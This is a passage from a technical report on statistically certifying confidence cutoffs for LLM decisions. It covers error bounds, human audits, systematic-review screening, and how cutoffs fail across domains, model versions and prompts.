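If the sample contains no mistakes, the formula reduces to (1 − U)ⁿ = δ. At 95% confidence, 59 accepted cases without a mistake support a bound of 5%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A bound of 1% requires 299 such cases. Each mistake in the sample increases the number of cases needed.

| Mistakes seen | Accepted cases needed for a 5% bound | Accepted cases needed for a 1% bound |
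|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 |

These figures assume the team chose a single cutoff in advance. If it chooses among ten cutoffs, the 299 rises to 528 and the 59 to 104. Models tend to write only a few round numbers, which helps a little because it leaves fewer cutoffs to correct for.

The table counts only accepted cases, so a cutoff that accepts half the stream needs a checked sample twice the table's figure. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) describes BARGAIN, a system that spends fewer checks on cases below the cutoff. It sets the cutoff for a cascade like the one at Khan Academy and counts the larger model's answers as correct. BARGAIN starts at the highest cutoff and checks only records above it until the evidence is strong enough, then moves to the next cutoff down. Its statistical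 test remains valid however often the program repeats it as records come in.

The guarantee also depends on the choice of bound. Dong and Shinnou offer a simpler method based on Hoeffding's inequality, but for 299 cases without a mistake it gives an upper bound of 7.1% instead of 1%. The normal approximation, by contrast, gives bounds that are too low when samples are small. Zeighami and colleagues found that an earlier system based on this approximation sometimes missed its target in more than 75% of runs, although the user had allowed only 10%.

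### Three of 22 pairs passed Shen's test

Shen applied the procedure to reported confidence in the 22 pairs of model and question set described earlier. The 200 questions used for recalibration also served as the checked sample, and each distinct confidence value in that sample was a candidate cutoff. With an error budget of 20% and 95% confidence, three pairs passed.

| Pair | Coverage on test questions | Accepted error rate on test questions |
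|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC science questions | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC science questions | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

With a budget of 10%, no pair passed.

The sample size explains some of these refusals. With 20 candidate cutoffs, about the average in Shen's data, a cutoff that accepts all 200 questions passes the 20% budget only if at most 24 answers (12%) are wrong. Gemma3-12B was wrong on 10.8% of the science questions in the test set, which is well within the budget even with no cutoff, yet it failed. A model with that error rate would make more than 24 mistakes in 200 questions about a quarter of the time. Qwen2.5-7B passed with the same error rate on its accepted answers, so the difference may be luck.

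The 10% budget is even harder to meet, because it allows at most 8 mistakes in 200 under the same assumptions. Qwen2.5-14B, with a true error rate near 8%, would make about 16. Showing that its error rate is below 10% would take a checked sample of roughly 2,000 science questions.

Weak discrimination matters more for the other 18 pairs that failed at 20%. These models were wrong on at least 24% of the test questions, so they could pass only if their confidence picked out a much more accurate group of answers. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.64, which makes such a group small or nonexistent. If a model was right on 75% of questions and its confidence ranked them perfectly, a cutoff could accept about 150 of the 200 sample questions without a mistake. The upper bound on the error rate among accepted answers would then be 3.9%, even after correcting for 20 cutoffs. The sample of 200 was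 therefore large enough to certify a useful signal, and a larger sample would not have made these models' confidence more informative.

Shen illustrates the result with two answers from Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, the one pair where the cutoff made a real difference. The model reported a confidence of 100 for one answer and 90 for the other, which answered a legal question about domestic violence. Recalibration changed these to 0.94 and 0.696. The certified cutoff was 0.702, so the rule accepted the first answer, which was right, and referred the second, which was wrong.

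### Agreement with human judges

In the best-known work of this kind, *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), models decide which of two responses to a prompt people would prefer. A decision counts as a mistake if it disagrees with the human verdict, or with the majority verdict when several people judged the same pair. The system starts with the cheapest model and moves to a more expensive one when the current model isn't confident enough. If the last model isn't confident enough either, the system gives no verdict.

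Jung and colleagues avoid splitting δ by testing the cutoffs in a fixed order, from highest to lowest, and stopping at the first failure. This procedure can approve a bad cutoff only if it first approves the highest bad one, which happens with probability at most δ. Every test can therefore use the full δ of 5%. In the example of 400 cases, the bound at a cutoff of 0.90 falls from 5.5% to 4.7%, so that cutoff passes and coverage rises from 65% to 82.5%. But an early failure ends the search. If the first cutoff accepts only 20 cases, it can't pass a 5% limit even with no mistakes among them, so the team should start with a cutoff that accepts enough cases.

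Tests of the method used 1,000 random splits of each dataset, with 500 checked cases and δ set at 10%. The tests on GPT-4 also compared the method with two simpler rules. One treats confidence as the probability of agreement, so a target of 90% agreement means a cutoff of 0.90. The other uses the lowest cutoff whose observed error rate is within the limit, without a bound. The success rate is the share of splits in which agreement on the remaining cases reached the target.

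| Rule | Summaries, 90% target: coverage | Summaries, 90% target: success | Chatbot answers, 85% target: coverage | Chatbot answers, 85% target: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face value | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Observed error rate | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Bound and fixed order, several models | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

A cutoff set from the observed error rate failed about half the time, as expected of a rule that aims exactly at the limit. Using the bound raised the success rate to the guaranteed 90% and reduced coverage only a little. The comparison makes the bound look slightly better than it is, because the rule that used it could also use two other models and a better confidence signal. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) repeated the test with an 85% target on four datasets, and on two of them the face-value rule never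 reached the target.

The guarantee would hold for any confidence signal, but a poor signal leaves few cases to accept. Jung and colleagues showed the model examples of different people's preferences and averaged its token probabilities across these prompts. They did not rely on reported confidence, which had an AUROC of only 0.55 for GPT-4-turbo on both datasets where they measured it.

Later work extends the method to harder judging tasks. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models pick the best of 5, 10 or 20 responses. With more responses, higher confidence became a less reliable sign of agreement with people, so their method first reduces the list to a few candidates and then applies a cutoff to the final choice. If the shortlist contains the human favourite 90% of the time and the final choice has a 10% error limit, the combined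 guarantee is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81% agreement. This figure also assumes that the shortlist is more reliable when the model is more confident, which they support with experiments but don't prove. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an uncertain judge searches the web for evidence and, if it is still uncertain, flags the case for human review.

### Guarantees that hold only on average

Some methods accept more cases but give a weaker guarantee. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) also controls the error rate of models that compare two responses. Among the checked cases that a cutoff accepts, its rule adds α for each right decision and subtracts 1 − α for each wrong one, and the cutoff passes if the total is at least 1. With α = 0.10, ten right decisions and no wrong ones are enough, whereas a Clopper-Pearson bound at 95% confidence would need 29.

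This guarantees that the accepted error rate, averaged over all the checked samples the team might have drawn, stays within 10%. In the experiments, the average was between 9.7% and 9.9%. Because that is so close to the limit, many individual samples probably led to cutoffs with error rates above 10%. A team usually draws only one sample, so Jung and colleagues' guarantee, which holds for at least 90% of samples, is more useful.

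Even the average can exceed the limit. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) constructed a counterexample to the method on which SCOPE is based. In it, the model is right on its most confident 10% of cases, wrong on the next 10%, right on the next 40% and wrong on the rest. With 25 checked cases and a limit of 20%, the rule's exact error rate on accepted cases is 20.8%. As the rule moves down through the cutoffs, the running total can rise and fall several times, and the rule picks the last cutoff at which the total happens to pass. SCOPE uses essentially the same rule, so the counterexample casts doubt on its theorem too.

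Their remedy uses one sample to certify a safe cutoff and a second to lower it by a limited amount. With a 20% limit, the less conservative of its two versions accepted 61 to 78% of answers to common-sense questions, depending on the model. On trivia questions, where the models were much less accurate, it found a safe starting cutoff for one model in only 2 of 100 runs.

### Cutoffs that target recall

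A bound on the accepted error rate does little to protect a review team from missing relevant studies. In the earlier example, 40 of the 9,800 exclusions were wrong. If the team checked 299 random exclusions, it would find no mistakes about 29% of the time and could declare an error rate of at most 1%. That bound would allow 98 wrong exclusions in a collection with only 100 relevant studies.

To target recall, the team needs a score for how likely each record is to be relevant, and it excludes records below a cutoff without reading them. It counts how many of the relevant records in its checked sample score above the cutoff, and the same binomial calculation gives a lower bound on recall. The team wants the highest cutoff whose lower bound meets the recall target, because a higher cutoff leaves fewer records to read.

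Zeighami and colleagues show that this version needs no correction for trying several cutoffs. Raising the cutoff never increases recall, either in the sample or in the whole collection. Let ρ be the lowest candidate cutoff whose true recall misses the target. If a higher cutoff passes the test, ρ must also pass, because its sample recall is at least as high. The team can therefore choose a bad cutoff only if ρ wrongly passes the test, which has probability at most δ. This argument fails for accepted error rates, because they can rise or fall as the cutoff increases.

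Abogunrin, Rey Sieiro and Lane presented *Calibrating Large Language Model Probabilities to Achieve Target Recall in Systematic Review* at a 2025 conference of ISPOR, a health-economics society. They used GPT-4o's token probabilities for "include" and "exclude" instead of asking the model for its confidence. They fitted a recalibration on 20% of the records from a completed review, chose a cutoff for the desired recall on another 20%, and tested it on the remaining 60%. On the test records, recall was 83% and precision, the share of inclusions that were correct, was 56%.

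The separate test set makes the 83% a fair estimate for that review. But the abstract gives neither the numerical target nor a bound, so it doesn't show that the method reached its target. A team that used the same split in a new review would have to screen 40% of the records before the model could exclude any.

Relevant records are scarce in such a sample. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, calculated how many are needed for searches through legal documents and scientific literature. To certify a recall of 80% with 95% confidence, a sample must contain at least 14 relevant documents, and with only 14 the search must have found them all. With 50 relevant documents it may miss 5, and with 158 it may miss 23. Larger samples therefore let a team stop closer to its recall target instead of reading many extra documents to be safe. They also make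 the test less vulnerable to labelling errors, since a single error could change the result when no misses are allowed.

At a prevalence of 1%, a random sample needs about 1,400 records to include 14 relevant ones. A recall target of 95% requires 59 relevant records, or a sample of about 5,900. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) gives a figure of 385 relevant documents, or a sample of 38,500, which is the number needed to estimate recall to within five percentage points in the worst case. Testing whether recall meets a minimum requires fewer.

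Many reviews are too small even for the easier test. The second review of Godhwani and Benrimoh had 71 finally included studies among 7,741 records. The binomial formula is too strict for such a small group, and an exact calculation reduces the required number of included studies from 59 to 37. Even so, people would have to check about 4,000 records to find 37 of them, which is more than half the work the model was supposed to save. Zeighami and colleagues prove that when a dataset has few relevant records, no method can guarantee a recall target and still exclude most of the irrelevant ones. Concentrating the sample on high-scoring records reduces the number people must check, but the team must then assume that few relevant records have low scores, and those low-scoring relevant records are the ones it fears missing.

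### What the certificate covers

Certifying a cutoff for a 5% limit means that, on average, at most 5% of accepted decisions from the same source are wrong. The 95% confidence applies to the certification procedure, which can approve a cutoff that exceeds the limit in up to one of every 20 samples. "Wrong" means different from the labels in the checked sample, so mistakes in those labels affect the guarantee.

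The limit applies to the average error rate across all accepted cases, not to each case, and cases just above the cutoff often have a much higher error rate than that average. Wang, Ye and colleagues lowered a cutoff for Qwen2.5-32B on common-sense questions and found that the error rate among all accepted answers rose from 5.4% to 7.8%, still within the 20% limit. Among the newly accepted answers, however, 23% were wrong.

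The error rate within a group of cases can exceed the limit in the same way, as it would for the title-only records in the earlier example under a 10% limit. A team that wants a guarantee for each group needs enough checked cases in each. With five groups, a 5% limit and 95% joint confidence, the team needs 90 accepted cases without a mistake in each group, or 450 in all. Salem and colleagues designed their method for this kind of control by group.

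The certificate also does not cover referred cases. When Wang, Ye and colleagues sent the referred common-sense questions to a larger model, the error rate was 8.0% for the accepted answers but 16.1% for the system as a whole. The certificate does not cover cases from a later or different source either, because the sample is not a random draw from those cases.

### Random audits of accepted cases

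Incoming cases can change over time, so a team needs new evidence about the ones nobody reads. It can get this by regularly picking accepted cases at random and having people decide them again from scratch. The team should sample from all cases above the cutoff, including those with a confidence of 100, because focusing on doubtful cases would miss mistakes made with high confidence.

Even a small audit detects a large rise in the error rate. If 10% of accepted cases are now wrong, a sample of 59 has only about a 0.2% chance of containing no mistakes. Certifying a low rate repeatedly requires larger samples, because each audit is another chance to pass by luck. For 12 monthly audits to support a 5% limit with joint confidence of 95%, each must contain 107 accepted cases without a mistake. Each result applies only to the month from which the team drew the cases.

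If an audit fails, the team should stop accepting cases or set a new cutoff from a fresh sample. It should not keep drawing samples until one passes. Lewis and colleagues criticise this kind of repeated sampling in legal searches, where teams often sample the unread documents, resume the search if they find relevant ones, and stop after the first clean sample. They illustrate the resulting bias with a search that stops once it has found half of the relevant documents in a sample. If the sample contains ten relevant documents, the search has on average found only about 45% of all relevant documents when it stops.

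The auditors must not see the model's decision. Recording disagreements between people and the model takes no extra work, but it can't replace an audit, because disagreement can stay low when people repeat the model's mistakes. *A Tale of Two Thresholds* (Nowak, Opalek and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of this problem using an older kind of classifier, with the method tuned on 60 systematic reviews and tested on 100 others. With realistic human errors, recall was at least 95%. When the simulated reviewers tended to repeat the classifier's mistakes, recall fell below 90%, while the number of disagreements and postponed decisions stayed low.

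## Whether a cutoff carries over to another domain, model or prompt

A team certifies a cutoff for one stream of cases, one model and one prompt, but it seldom keeps all three fixed. A review group moves on to a different disease, a supplier replaces the model, or somebody rewrites the instructions. To see what can go wrong, let w(q) be the share of cases for which the model reports confidence q, and let e(q) be the share of those cases that it decides wrongly. The accepted error rate at a cutoff t is

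Σ w(q)e(q) / Σ w(q), with both sums over all q ≥ t.

Changing the domain, model or prompt can alter w, e or both. The software can measure w by counting the numbers the model writes, but measuring e requires people to check decisions.

### From science questions to common misconceptions

Shen tested a change of domain with five of the open models described earlier. Shen set a cutoff for each model, meant to keep the error rate among its accepted answers within 20% on school science questions, then applied the same cutoffs to TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. All five models' error rates exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

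| Model | Error rate, all science questions | Error rate, all misconception questions | Misconception answers accepted | Accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.2% | 21.5% | 99.8% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 30.8% | 99.8% | 30.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | 10.8% | 32.9% | 99.4% | 32.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 24.2% | 49.3% | 95.9% | 49.6% |
| Gemma3-4B | 27.4% | 58.8% | 14.4% | 50.6% |

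Four of the cutoffs accepted nearly every answer, so the error rate among accepted answers was almost the same as the error rate without a cutoff. For the first three models in the table, this is partly because they were wrong on at most 12.1% of the science questions and would have met the 20% limit there without a cutoff. The cutoff for Gemma3-4B held back most answers, but half of those it accepted were wrong.

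Reported confidence hardly changed on the harder questions. Its median stayed at 0.80 or above, while these five models' error rates rose by 13 to 31 points. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that such results are unsurprising because models learn how people express confidence, not how often people are right when they express it. TruthfulQA is an especially severe test of this because people state misconceptions as confidently as facts.

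Much larger models can behave the same way. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* used two tasks, a short quiz on reading charts and a set of harder questions that required combining information from several financial documents. GPT-5.6 Sol reported an average confidence of 97.9 on the quiz and was right 97.1% of the time. Its confidence was no lower on the document questions when it was given only the relevant documents, but it was right only 83% of the time. Claude Fable 5's average confidence rose from 89 on the quiz to about 92 on the document questions, while its accuracy fell from 97.1% to 89.4%.

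Shen also tried to rescue the transferred cutoffs with temperature scaling. This form of recalibration converts a confidence c to log-odds, divides by a constant T and converts the result back:

ĉ = σ(log(c / (1 − c)) / T), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A T above 1 pulls every confidence towards 0.5. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best T was 0.97 on the science questions and 8.94 on the misconceptions. A reported 0.95 stays at 0.95 on the science questions but becomes 0.58 on the misconceptions.

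With a separate temperature (T) for each question set and one cutoff on the corrected scale, the error rate among Gemma3-12B's accepted answers fell from 32.6% to 20.9%, but the cutoff accepted only about a third of its answers. Llama3.1-8B's error rate stayed near 50%. Its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones on the misconception questions (AUROC 0.52), and rescaling can't improve a ranking. The corrected cutoff accepted no answers from Gemma3-4B. Its best T was 57.8, which turns a reported confidence of 0.95 into 0.51. Temperature scaling can't move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it, so it can't correct a model that reports high confidence but is right only 41% of the time.

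Using the correction in a new domain would still require checking cases there, because Shen fitted it on 200 misconception questions with known answers. A team with such a sample could simply set a new cutoff. Different models also needed different corrections. On the 14 combinations of model and question set that temperature scaling could handle, the average calibration error was 0.157 with one temperature (T) for everything and 0.155 with one T per question set. It fell to 0.072 only with a separate T for each model on each question set.

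### One cutoff across ten reviews

In abstract screening, every new review is to some extent a new domain. In the ten reviews that Liu and colleagues screened with a cutoff of 0.9, the share of records sent to the more expensive model ranged from 4.8% to 32.5%. If people read those records instead, a review of 3,000 records would leave them about 140 abstracts to read at the lowest share and about 970 at the highest.

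Some of this variation is desirable, because more records should go to people when a review is harder. The four reviews with the smallest shares of records below the cutoff also had the four highest F1 scores, from 0.66 to 0.73. This suggests that GPT-4.1-mini's confidence varied with difficulty, but it is only rough evidence, because F1 depends on how many records are relevant as well as on the model's skill.

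Re-examining the records below the cutoff did not make the reviews equally safe. Before the second model re-examined anything, GPT-4.1-mini had found 95% of the relevant records in one review and only 29% in another. In the latter review, 21% of records fell below the cutoff, and re-examining them raised F1 only from 0.33 to 0.35. The share of records below the cutoff would not have shown how many relevant ones GPT-4.1-mini had missed. GPT-5's sensitivity also differed widely between OLIVER's two psychiatric reviews.

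Liu and colleagues chose 0.9 after comparing it with 0.7 and 0.8 on these same ten reviews. That cutoff gave the best or joint-best F1 in eight of them, but this doesn't show how well it would work on a new review.

Even a proper test on ten unseen reviews would leave much uncertainty about the next review, because the relevant sample size is the number of reviews, however many thousands of records they contain. If a cutoff met its error limit in all ten, we could apply the zero-mistake formula from the previous section to reviews instead of cases. At 95% confidence, the cutoff could still exceed its limit in up to 26% of future reviews, even if they resembled the past ones as closely as a random draw would. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 reviews without a failure.

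### More text, more confidence

Changing what a model reads can also change its confidence without a matching change in accuracy. *Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) compared open models' ratings of scientific papers from OpenReview, a site that publishes peer reviews, with human reviewers' ratings. Five models rated papers on a ten-point scale from the title, keywords and abstract. In a second experiment, nine models, including the same five, read the full text.

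With abstracts alone, confidence was spread between 0.5 and 1.0. With the full text, it narrowed to between 0.7 and 1.0, with very few values below 0.6. For the five models in both experiments, the average distance from the human rating hardly changed, from 3.05 points with abstracts to 2.99 with full texts, though Llama-3.3-70B did worse with the full text. A cutoff of 0.65 would have referred some abstract-only ratings but accepted almost all the full-text ones, even though the average error was nearly the same. The two experiments also used different prompts, so the extra text may not account for the whole rise in confidence. Human ratings are also an imperfect standard, since reviewers of the same paper typically differ by 1 to 1.5 points.

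The models' error depended far more on the mix of papers than on the amount of text. The models were off by an average of 0.55 to 1.02 points on papers that people had rated between 7 and 10, and by 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers rated 3 or lower. Much of this gap arose because the models gave nearly every paper a high score, with averages between 7.6 and 9.0. Confidence was high for both groups. The same model with the same cutoff would therefore look accurate at a venue that receives mostly strong papers and inaccurate at one that receives many weak ones.

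### Adjusting for distance from familiar topics

A team that can tell how unfamiliar a new review is might lower the model's confidence accordingly. Chan, He and Verspoor (2025) tested this in *Temperature-based calibration of pretrained language models for automated systematic review screening*, using 8,608 systematic reviews with more than 540,000 abstracts. They trained BERT and BioBERT, two older and much smaller language models, to screen abstracts, and compared three ways of choosing the temperature T.

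Their own method represents each review as an embedding, a list of numbers that places reviews on similar subjects close together. It then measures how far the new review lies from the centre of the training reviews, using the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to differences in directions where the training reviews vary little. This distance determines T for the whole review.

A single fixed temperature gave the best calibration on topics like those in the training data, while the distance-based method did best on unfamiliar topics. A team would therefore benefit from the distance adjustment mainly on unfamiliar topics, where the fixed temperature is least reliable. A third method, with more adjustable parameters, tended to overfit the validation data.

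Applying the method to reported confidence would take further work. Chan and colleagues adjusted the scores of classifiers they had trained themselves, so they knew which reviews counted as familiar. Outsiders don't know what a commercial model was trained on, and would have to measure a new review's distance from reviews they had already checked themselves. A single T per review also leaves the ranking of its records unchanged, as any strictly increasing recalibration does.

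### Fifteen models on the same questions

A cutoff chosen for one model may not suit another, because models use the confidence scale differently. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for the probability that each answer was right. Fifty questions required spatial reasoning, fifty required precise arithmetic, fifty asked for a particular word in a well-known text, and fifty asked for practically unknowable facts, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

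The last column of the table gives the Brier score each model would have had if it had reported its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. If accuracy is a, that score is a(1 − a). Lower scores are better.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
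| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| GPT-5, standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
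| GPT-5, high | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.208 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare the models with someone who guesses at random among four options and always reports 25%. That person's expected Brier score is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The comparison is harsh on a model that is right much more often than a guesser. Claude Opus 4.1 fell just short of the random baseline but clearly beat a constant forecast at its own accuracy, so its confidence did carry information. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than their constant forecasts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about the same. A human volunteer, who had one minute per question and access to the internet, scored 0.105.

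The paper concludes that newer models are not always better calibrated, but only one result supports this. Within each Claude line, every newer version had a lower (better) Brier score than the one before, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score of all, but it belongs to a cheaper product line. Still, a team that moved from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.1 Flash-Lite would have got a worse score despite the higher version number.

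Good results on this benchmark also depend on recognising questions that nobody could be expected to answer, which make up at least a quarter of it. The difficulty of abstracts and student answers is seldom so obvious. Gemini 3.1 Pro shared first place on this benchmark, but on the financial documents in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, when given only the relevant files, it reported confidence between 90 and 100 for all 122 scored answers. Its confidence averaged 99.9, and 85% of the answers were correct.

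### The same cutoff on six newer models

The financial-document audit in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* is closer to screening, because the models had to judge from supplied text. It covered 41 questions, each asked three times. In one condition, the model received only the files that contained the answer, and in the other it had to search the full collection. The published counts are detailed enough to work out what a cutoff of 90 would have done.

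| Model | Relevant files: accepted | Relevant files: accepted error rate | Full collection: accepted | Full collection: accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 17.1% | 96% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 14.8% | 84% | 20.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 89% | 14.4% | 82% | 21.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 80% | 7.1% | 69% | 8.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79% | 5.2% | 66% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 85% | 4.8% | 62% | 6.6% |

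With the relevant files, the models' overall accuracy ranged from 83% to 89%, so a buyer comparing accuracy would have seen little difference between them. But at a cutoff of 90, the error rate among accepted answers ranged from 4.8% to 17.1%. The cutoff referred none of GPT-5.6 Sol's mistakes, while it referred 26 of Fable 5's 123 answers, including 8 of its 13 mistakes.

Comparing the two conditions also tests a change of domain with the questions held constant. Qwen3.8-Max's confidence adapted fairly well. Its overall accuracy fell from 87% to 74%, but many more of its answers dropped below 90, and its accepted error rate rose only from 4.8% to 6.6%. Fable 5 also became less confident, but its accepted error rate roughly doubled, from 5 mistakes in 97 accepted answers to 9 in 81. That increase could easily be due to chance.

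These error rates are probably too high, because the automatic grader sometimes marked a correct answer wrong for using a different date format or abbreviation. A provisional regrading lowered the share of wrong answers with a confidence of at least 80 from the 72% given earlier to about 50%. Two of the 41 questions were also defective. The audit doesn't rank the models, because the differences in accuracy between them are within sampling error. The difference in how the models use the scale doesn't depend on the grader, because it involves only the numbers they wrote.

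Neither this audit nor the 15-model benchmark includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The figures for their predecessors are a poor substitute because neighbouring versions can differ greatly.

### Telling a model that it is overconfident

Changing only the prompt can change the confidence a model reports. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) mainly compares reported confidence with token probabilities, but it also tests two additions to a prompt. Ten models judged whether a source text supported a claim, on 2,700 examples from nine tasks. The plain prompt asked for a verdict of true or false and a confidence from 0 to 100, and explained what each range of confidence meant.

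One addition warned the model, "You have been consistently overconfident in past evaluations." It added that the model was especially overconfident when it answered "False", and told it to look for reasons it might be wrong before giving a high number. The other addition, called self-debate, told the model to argue first that the claim was supported and then that it wasn't, before deciding.

The table shows the average change, in percentage points, from the plain prompt. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported claims. Calibration error is a version of ECE in which every bin contains the same number of answers.

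| Addition | Balanced accuracy, older models | Balanced accuracy, newer models | Calibration error, older models | Calibration error, newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | −0.7 | 0.0 | −4.5 | −3.6 |
| Self-debate | −0.8 | +0.3 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Both | −1.8 | +0.7 | −4.5 | −3.1 |

The warning produced essentially all the improvement in calibration in all ten models. For GPT-4.1, it cut the calibration error from 11.2% to 4.0%. Self-debate alone had almost no effect on calibration, and when Hsiao added it to the warning, it made calibration about two points worse for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

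Both additions also spread the numbers more evenly over the scale. That helps in placing a cutoff only if the new values separate right verdicts from wrong ones, since random numbers would also be spread evenly. The Brier scores, which reflect both calibration and discrimination, provide some evidence of a real gain. With both additions, they improved in 67 of 90 combinations of model and task, and none became significantly worse. Hsiao doesn't report accepted error rates at any fixed cutoff.

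The drop in accuracy occurred in the older models. Hsiao labels the groups "pre-2025" and "post-2025", although the older one includes GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out in April and June 2025. The newer one runs from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5.4. Hsiao attributes the difference to newer models' ability to follow a more complicated prompt without losing track of the verdict. As evidence, Hsiao compared each model's written verdicts with the best verdicts obtainable by applying a threshold to its confidence. With the full prompt, the two nearly matched in newer models, but older models' confidence contained information that their written verdicts did not reflect.

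The full prompt warned models that an apparently false claim often has a valid reading that makes it true, and older models may have taken that too literally. When Hsiao removed the warning, four of the five older models regained 1.3 to 1.6 points of balanced accuracy. This fits the explanation but doesn't rule out others. Whatever the cause, prompting advice that was sound for one generation of models can be wrong for the next.

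The warning described every model's past performance in the same way, regardless of its actual record. It reduced calibration error because these models were overconfident on this task. In the 15-model benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, and the same warning could make such a model's calibration worse. If the warning lowers many of the confidence numbers, a cutoff of 0.90 chosen with the plain prompt will also refer more cases, including some that the team had good evidence for accepting.

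### Small changes of wording, and longer conversations

A more neutral change of wording may have little effect on the average reported confidence. Shen reworded the prompt for three models on the misconception questions. Accuracy shifted by at most four points, and the median confidence was still 0.90 to 0.95. Shen concludes that the overconfidence comes from the models rather than from one particular prompt.

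The effect on ranking was less reassuring, with AUROC between 0.54 and 0.58 for all three models under the new wording. Qwen2.5-14B had an AUROC of 0.63 with the original wording, the only case on these questions in which Shen could certify a cutoff. The fall to 0.58 or less looks small but could make that cutoff fail, which Shen did not test.

A case's position in a conversation can also affect its reported confidence. *Not One Belief* (2026) studied question answering over several turns and found that reported confidence changed mainly in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, where it followed how far the conversation had gone more than the evidence presented. If a screening tool handles many records in one conversation to save money, a cutoff tested on separate requests would need to be tested again, because the same record could get a different number in fiftieth place than in first.

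### Model updates and reasoning settings

Model updates can shift the whole confidence scale within a few months. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI, asked OpenAI models for their confidence in their answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83% |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 96% | 80% |
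| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57% |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34% |

All four are badly calibrated, but they would send a review team very different amounts of work. A cutoff of 0.9 that accepted most of o1's answers would probably have sent a large share of o3's to human reviewers. A model update doesn't always bring both a wider range of confidence values and better calibration. In *A calibration benchmark for LLM beliefs*, a small and by its own account underpowered test on biological classification, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used more distinct confidence values than Sonnet 5 but was worse calibrated.

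The reasoning setting, which controls how much a model works through a case before it answers, can matter as much as the choice of model. In the 15-model benchmark, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, with no further gain at high effort. At low effort, the full model did no better than the much smaller Mini and Nano versions. These differences are uncertain because scores varied by about 0.01 to 0.02 between runs at some settings. In the peer-review study, Akella and colleagues raised the reasoning effort and added explicit scoring advice to the prompt, which together brought two models' ratings 0.75 and 0.94 points closer to those of human reviewers. They made both changes at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

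A new model may also fail to give a usable number. GPT-5 Nano gave no valid answer to 18.7% of the benchmark's questions, mostly because it refused to reproduce copyrighted text. Shen could recover a confidence from only 71.6% of the smallest Llama model's answers. Sending such cases to people is safe, but it adds work that would not show up in a test on valid answers alone.

### What a new check involves

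A change of model version, reasoning setting or prompt wording therefore calls for a new check before the cutoff is used again. The quickest step is to compare the share of cases above the cutoff before and after the change. A large shift is a warning that w has changed, but the absence of a shift is little evidence that w has stayed the same. In Shen's test, four models still had at least 95.9% of their answers above the cutoff, while up to half of those answers were wrong.

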